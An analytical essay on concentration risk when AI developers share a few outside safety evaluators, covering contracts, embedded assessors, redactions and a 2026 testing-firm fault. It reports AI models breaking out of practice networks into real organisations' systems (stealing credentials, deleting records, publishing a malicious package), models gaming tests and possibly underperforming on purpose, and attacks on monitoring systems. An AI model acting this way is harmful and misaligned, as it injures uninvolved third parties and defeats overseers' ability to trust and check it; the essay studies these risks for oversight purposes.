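# Concentration risk when AI developers share the same few safety evaluators

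## What concentration risk is and what AI evaluators do

Concentration risk is the risk that one supplier's failure harms many organisations at once because they all rely on it. Bankers first used the phrase for lending too much to a single borrower. Financial supervisors now also use it for banks' dependence on the companies that supply them with computing, payment systems and other services.

Artificial intelligence has a newer and smaller version of the same problem. Developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They let outside evaluators, which may be firms, nonprofits or government institutes, test their models for danger or review their safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do this work rigorously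 and securely. The same evaluators work with competing developers.

### One bank's reliance and a whole sector's

Suppose a bank rents the computers behind its card payments from one cloud company. If the cloud company goes down for a day, the bank's customers cannot pay by card. The bank has relied too heavily on one provider, and it bears most of the damage itself. Its managers can see the risk in their own contracts and can reduce it, for instance by paying a second cloud company to serve as a backup.

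Now suppose ten banks use that same cloud company. Each may have chosen it sensibly, perhaps because it is the cheapest and most reliable. But if the company has an outage, a customer whose card fails cannot fall back on an account at another of the ten, and shops lose a large part of the day's takings. This is concentration across a sector, and no single bank's managers are well placed to notice it because they do not see which providers their rivals use.

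Suppose, for illustration, that any provider fails on one day in a hundred. On average, a tenth of a bank is out of action per day, whether the ten banks use ten unrelated providers or share one. But if ten providers fail independently, three or more banks go down together only about once in twenty-four years. With one shared provider, all ten go down together three or four times a year. The shared provider might be better run than ten small ones. If it failed on only one day in five hundred, the average loss would fall by four fifths, but every failure would still hit all ten banks at once. So there is a real case for sharing, but it is hard to judge how much rarer failures must become to make up for hitting every bank.

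Concentration risk depends partly on substitutability, which is how quickly and fully another supplier can take over. A bank can change its stationery supplier in an afternoon, but moving its ledger of accounts to different software may take years, and the new software may lack functions that the old one had. Replacing a supplier is harder for a whole sector than for one firm, because the replacement needs enough capacity for everybody. For example, a cloud company that could take on one bank that has lost its provider this week may not have capacity for ten.

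Criticality is the amount of harm that follows if a service stops. It rises with the importance of what the service supports and the number of organisations that use it, and falls if they can easily replace it. A provider's size is a poor guide to how critical it is. A firm of forty people may well be critical if it runs the only system for settling some kind of trade, while a giant company that sells office furniture to banks is not.

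These ideas also apply to AI evaluators, but an evaluator's failure can be harder to detect. Everyone notices within minutes when a payment system stops working, whereas an evaluator's wrong judgement can look exactly like a right one until somebody gets hurt.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their work for research and non-commercial publication if OpenAI first reviews the text and approves it in writing. Confidential material includes unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers every evaluator payment, in money or free use of its models, but some decline. The payment never depends on the results. *Frontier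 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such contracts vary and are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. The model usually stays on the developer's machines, and the evaluator's software sends it requests over a connection called an API. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it received the final version, another version labelled "railfree", and the model's raw written reasoning. Evaluators may also get a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. They need this because when a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one.

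Evaluators get access that a developer would not give the public. Anthropic's released models have filters that block prohibited cyber activity as it happens, while its cyber evaluators work on pre-release models with weaker safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes asking all these evaluators to commit to a set of best practices. Evaluators also have their own security routines. METR (2026), for example, reports that it runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

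The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, published guidance on building tests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and only then choose tasks, checking that the tasks measure that and not something related. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. Many evaluators reuse public sets of questions, which saves work and makes results easier to compare. But a model trained on those questions will score too high, which is a reason to keep some questions private.

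Modern models also take actions, often over many steps, so evaluators have to build a harness and an environment for them. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The environment is where the model works, such as an imitation company network for it to attack. Evaluators often try to seal such networks off from the internet. When this precaution failed at one testing firm in 2026, models from four developers broke into real systems.

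The evaluator then runs the tests, and the results depend heavily on how much effort goes into them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a score obtained on a small budget is a lower bound on the model's ability.

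Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Evaluators also have to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose, which it may do if it recognises a test.

In its write-up, the evaluator should state what claim and model version it tested, what tools and budget it used, and how it checked for these distortions. The draft then goes to the developer. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. A developer can ask for cuts to protect trade secrets or security, and readers cannot directly tell whether a cut also removed something embarrassing.

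Evaluators have found partial remedies for redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and gave its opinion of the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Both remedies can be perfectly honest, but they work only as long as the public believes the evaluator. Buck, writing on LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for any report whose conclusion rests on facts that it does not state. Buck does not mean the term as a criticism, and will probably replace it because it sounds so negative.

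The developer alone decides whether to release the model. It usually publishes a system card, a document that reports its tests and safeguards, often with a summary of the outside findings. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes its decision to deploy as "informed by" the testing, which fits the evaluators' advisory role. OpenAI's published terms give evaluators no veto. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

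### Four kinds of work

People use "evaluation" loosely for jobs that need different skills and different access. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as find a flaw in a program or plan a laboratory procedure. Red-teaming means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave. The two can require different versions of the same model, because capability testers want the safeguards off and red-teamers who are probing those safeguards need them on. Red-teaming can also target something other than a model. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, includes a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company.

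An evaluator reviewing a risk report may run no tests. The developer writes an argument that its model poses little danger, and the evaluator, often with access to unpublished evidence, judges whether the argument holds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, in part because it drew on a staff survey that METR thought showed little about the overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that reviews are also limited because documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in operation.

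Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that one organisation gains much by doing both. If that is right, a developer that loses its capability tester cannot simply replace it with its report reviewer, so a count of all evaluators overstates how many could replace any one of them.

An embedded evaluator is meant to work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. OpenAI signed its first such agreements in November 2026, with four organisations, but the terms are narrower than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can see some internal models and training processes, but none of them can read the company's internal messages. At one of the four organisations, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved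 list. Assessors may publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the scheme but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Deeper access would make these evaluators more useful but also harder to replace, since a newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

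### How a shared evaluator can fail its clients

Imagine an evaluator called Larkfield that tests the biological and cyber skills of models for five competing developers.

Larkfield might stop operating, for example because its founders fall out and a court freezes its accounts. If three of its clients have models ready for release that month, each can wait, release without the outside test, or look for another evaluator, which will need a contract, secure access and a working harness before it can run anything. This failure is called *unavailability*. It is visible to everyone, and it is the failure most like a cloud outage at a bank.

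A *spreading fault* is an error or security breach at the evaluator that affects every client. For example, if five developers have given Larkfield access to their unreleased models, a thief who steals one Larkfield engineer's password could reach all five models with their safeguards off, even if each developer has guarded its own systems well. A mistake in Larkfield's scoring software would distort all five companies' results in the same direction.

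With a *shared blind spot*, the evaluator overlooks the same danger in every model it tests. Larkfield's biologists all trained as virologists and wrote excellent tests about viruses, but the newest models have become expert in crop diseases, which nobody at Larkfield thought to test for. All five models pass, and an audit would find Larkfield's procedures in order. A government official who reads the five favourable reports may take them for five separate reassurances, although they all rely on the same tests.

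The last kind, *loss of trust*, can happen even if the tests are flawless. If one of the five developers buys a stake in Larkfield, the other four will no longer want to give their unreleased models to a competitor's partner, and outsiders will begin to discount Larkfield's reports. Ordinary fees create a milder form of this problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it still relies on developers for access and free use of their models. Unlike an outage, a loss of trust also casts doubt on Larkfield's past reports, including those on models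 that millions of people already use.

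## Who tests the leading developers' models

Some real evaluators have about as many competing clients as the fictional Larkfield. METR has worked with six developers, and a US government centre has agreements with five. Irregular, the testing firm whose set-up failed in 2026, was working with models from four.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which appeared in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this concentration by tracing every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help to test.

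Money for outside evaluation comes largely from a small group of charities, companies and governments. Any small market will look somewhat concentrated by chance, but researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Two evaluators with different staff and different tests can still depend on the same funder. If that funder loses interest in AI, both evaluators shrink in the same year, and a developer that was counting on one as a backup for the other may lose both.

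The researchers call their map preliminary, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Some outside tests never appear in a system card, so the true outside share could be higher than a third. The 68 per cent figure counts evaluations without weighting them by effort, so a set of questions run in an afternoon counts as much as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards. Still, with two outside evaluations per card, better disclosure seems unlikely to reveal a market with many evaluators.

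### Nine evaluators and their clients

METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has the next widest reach. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to updated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

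| Evaluator | What it is and what it does | Developers | Money and staff, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; tests how well models work on their own, reviews risk reports, attacks monitoring systems | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | About $71 million in new commitments in six months of 2026; takes no fees for its risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation; looks for deception and sabotage by models | OpenAI | Six staff on its OpenAI pilot |
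| Irregular | Private firm; tests cyber skills | The four developers in its 2026 incident | – |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit; studies biological risks | Anthropic | – |
| Transluce | Nonprofit; studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation | OpenAI | No fee for its OpenAI pilot |
| Goodfire | Company; analyses what happens inside a model | OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |
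| Faculty | Accenture's specialist AI business; red-teams models and tests safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic pays; it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute; tests cyber skills and model behaviour | Anthropic, OpenAI | Public money |
| CAISI | Government centre; tests cyber, chemical and biological capabilities | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Public money |

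The developers column may be incomplete, since a name may be missing only because neither the developer nor the evaluator has published anything. The evaluators do different jobs. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had at least two outside evaluators in the summer of 2026. METR published its findings in June, and in July, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo assessed the model for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming" (roughly, secretly pursuing a goal the user did not set). For most specialities, the table lists no more than two or three evaluators, and often one of them is a government.

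The government institutes also have ties to the nonprofits. METR is a partner of the UK institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium set up around CAISI's predecessor. These ties probably improve everyone's methods, but they could also give METR and a government tester the same blind spots.

### Evaluators move in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The details shook the field, NPR reports, and public worry about catastrophic risks grew. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei noted that bank regulators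 sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, and he committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires less. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises it, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which leaves largely open what those partners may see. A developer could therefore honour the Accord and still break its own chief executive's promise, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly done so.

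Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. The removed information could include evidence for those conclusions.

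### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first big report under these terms came out on 5 November. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models do most of the work of building their successors might advance faster than anyone can check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's pledge, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

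METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals'. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

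Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more a developer gets out of the same computing power.

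Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an account of how one company doubled its pace would be valuable to the others. But outsiders would need the same facts to test the claim, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. NPR reports that the estimate has already raised concern about how close the top companies are to automating their own research, and that some people in the field want new regulation. If METR made a mistake in its analysis, Anthropic's staff are the people most likely to catch it. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work without making anything confidential public, which seems to me a better remedy than disputing each redaction.

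METR published a shorter review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also volunteered that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which suggests that METR was not just trying to please Anthropic.

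### Accenture's billion

On 18 September Anthropic announced another embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work and will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

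Accenture could make the market much bigger, and it is large enough to survive losing any one AI client, which a firm of thirty people may not be. But Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic concedes that this is a problem, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, and would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a frightening report about a leading model could hurt those sales. Faculty's work may still be good, but the evaluator with the most money behind it is among those with the most obvious reasons to go easy on a client.

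### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

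Apollo Research has the longest planned stay inside a developer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

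Apollo will publish two reports, but it agreed to an unusual rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI's attestation before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

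METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (collecting the reward without doing the task properly). Goodfire's researchers will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and OpenAI probably has three independent assessors.

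Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. Von Arx values such interviews because employees can tell an evaluator what it is missing. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Both accounts could be accurate, since assessors can have deep access in some areas and none in others. But Transluce, which has no motive to play down its own project, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

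### Working on the developer's terms

Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail, and they show how much control a developer keeps. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant any request for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap because a developer's unreleased models may be its most capable, and the public has no other way to learn about them.

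In return, Transluce got some useful protections. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If several evaluators do the same, a developer will find it harder to quietly choose the one that asks for the least.

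All these projects are short. The METR and Redwood Research staff who attacked OpenAI's monitoring had three weeks. Transluce has six, starting in early December, though it and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in 2027. METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Apollo has four months. A new OpenAI employee would not learn much about how the company works in six weeks, and an evaluator has to spend part of that time finding out whom to ask.

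A developer can also narrow a review after it has begun. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. METR has also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

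A concentrated market may be better in one respect, because an evaluator that works with six developers can risk annoying one of them, while a newcomer with a single client probably can't. METR can also test released models without asking for permission, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But then it has only the same access as the public, so it cannot see the training data or unreleased models.

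A theft like the one imagined at Larkfield could do more harm at a larger evaluator. METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents in March 2026, and it reported on OpenAI's monitoring in October. Somebody who broke into METR might learn how to evade the monitors at both companies, which are rivals. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that somebody had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information either time.

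### Friends and former colleagues

The sharpest criticism of these arrangements came before most of them had started. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot take back. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, the law would not let an accountant audit a company under such conditions, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

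METR has since addressed part of this concern. In the November report, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. But disclosure does not remove a tie, and someone who declines an offer this year may accept one next year. Most people who know enough to test the most capable models are people developers want to hire, so any evaluator would have this problem to some degree. Adding a second evaluator that recruited from the same circle of friends would not solve it. Faculty might be more distant socially, but it has closer financial ties.

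Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot stop its supervisor from examining something, but when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only report this. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore holds for where the evaluators work, but not for their authority.

### What developers do with the findings

Developers respond to outside findings, at least when doing so takes little effort. After its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in spring 2026, METR expected the public version to include changes that its updated review already took into account. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the monitoring weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI also worked with CAISI to find and fix security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users.

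These are repairs to documents and software. No developer in these cases cancelled a release or held back a model because of what an outsider found. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, and they may well have, but the company is the only source for this claim. If repairs are the main benefit of outside testing, losing a shared evaluator for a few months would leave more bugs in several companies' products at once. The loss would be much worse if outside tests sometimes stop a dangerous release. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

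The law gives evaluators only modest support. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not oblige them to hire any. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign this voluntary code, as one way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act, promise independent outside evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks. But a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case it must take the added uncertainty into account but can still release the model, so the requirement is weakest when evaluators are scarce.

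## One testing firm's fault at four AI developers

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. It had about 50 employees in September 2026, a little over a year after announcing an $80 million funding round, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the real internet from Irregular's practice networks and broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

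Developers bring in Irregular shortly before they release a model. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm runs the new model and at least one other, for comparison, through thousands of simulated attacks, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Many of these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The usual filters are off, as in other capability tests.

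### An open connection and a real name

In one of Irregular's scenarios, a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company wants data from an off-limits database, and the model has to help. Irregular's engineers built an imitation of the company's network and made up a name for it. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed that it matched a little-known real domain. The model's instructions gave both the name and the target's addresses inside the imitation network. In most runs the model stayed inside that network, but in a handful, often after hundreds of steps, it targeted the real domain.

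It should not have been able to reach that domain. Anthropic's prompt told its model Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and OpenAI's models were also told they were offline. Accounts of why the connection was open differ slightly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misconfiguration and "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that these evaluations typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers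 had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards.

A checklist would catch a forgotten setting, but a misunderstanding is harder to catch because each side can check its own work and find nothing wrong. If Irregular's staff thought that a test needed the internet while the developer's staff wrote a prompt saying there was none, both did their jobs as they understood them. Irregular argues that some tests need a connection to be realistic, since real attackers have one. Its list of lessons also begins with clearer communication about how each test is set up, which suggests that a misunderstanding was at least part of the problem.

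### What happened to the real organisations

Of the four developers, Anthropic has reported the most. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the shared name in four runs, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In a third scenario, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

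Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not finish the exercise. It tried to abort the task, but an error in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times, Infosecurity Magazine reports. It then carried on and broke into third parties' systems. Both the harness error and Irregular's open connection contributed to the incident.

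The other developers described less damage and gave less detail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had exploited one real website and had found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular saw no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still going on. EconoTimes reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database during a test in early July, before its release. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May. It retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), and Google said that it caused no damage, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

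These are the companies' own assessments, and the public does not know who the victims are. The victims themselves may not have known they were affected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

### How the fault came to light

Neither Irregular nor its clients noticed the open connection for about half a year. They found it after OpenAI (2026) disclosed a breach with a different cause on 21 July. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had attacked Hugging Face. Models in Irregular's environments didn't need to escape because the environments were already open. But the disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its old transcripts to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet during a test.

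Most of the dates below come from the companies. In a letter about the incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) gives the date of Meta's disclosure. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026) gives the dates of Irregular's account and Anthropic's second report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems |
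| April | Earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 changes a real website's database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops its cyber evaluations and identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
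| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its incident |
| 7 August | Press report that Irregular will not say whether other clients were affected |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that outside cyber evaluations have resumed |
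| 9 September | Anthropic adds the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal* |

### One fault or nine incidents

Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic alone counts four incidents in seven runs, and it said in its first report that each of the original three involved a different scenario.

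The scenario with the unlucky name explains Opus 4.7's attacks, the website that OpenAI's model exploited, and at least some of Gemini's break-ins, but it cannot explain the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. All of these cases involved an open internet connection, so it is fair to call that a single fault in Irregular's set-up, though it affected several scenarios. By the developers' own figures, it led to nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta.

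The number of victims is less certain. Irregular says different models attacked the same real domain, so an organisation in Anthropic's report may also appear in OpenAI's or Google's. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) misdates some of the incidents by placing them all in May, which is right for Google but not for Anthropic or Meta.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's way of counting. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he told The Record in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. This seems right. An engineer repairing the fault can treat it as one problem, but measuring how much damage a shared evaluator can do requires counting all the break-ins.

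Irregular also stresses that the break-ins were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although that total includes tests that didn't involve Irregular. But a shared evaluator runs many tests. If one run in 20,000 went wrong and each new model went through 5,000 runs, a developer would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one break-in per model. Across ten models from several developers, the chance of the evaluator causing at least one would be about 92 per cent.

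The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Its staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, so preparing for an outside review uncovered an incident before the reviewers had started work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found nothing else as serious. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity. The other developers' lower counts may be partly due to smaller searches.

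### What each company could see

Each developer could read the transcripts of its own models. Only Irregular worked with all four, but this did not help it detect the problem until late July. Irregular says its logs are full of attacks because the models are there to carry them out, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly all of this activity. A real break-in hundreds of steps into such a log is easy to miss. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services."

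Another evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, handled a similar incident much better. In late July, models it was testing also took unauthorised actions on the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation started, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. This was a different kind of test, in which the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and so had more reason to monitor it. Still, the incident shows that an evaluator can detect unauthorised actions before a client reports them.

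Irregular warned OpenAI within two days of Anthropic alerting it, and says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI said in its statement of 4 August that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other companies. So at least one client knew that the fault was shared, but outsiders had no way to find out how widely.

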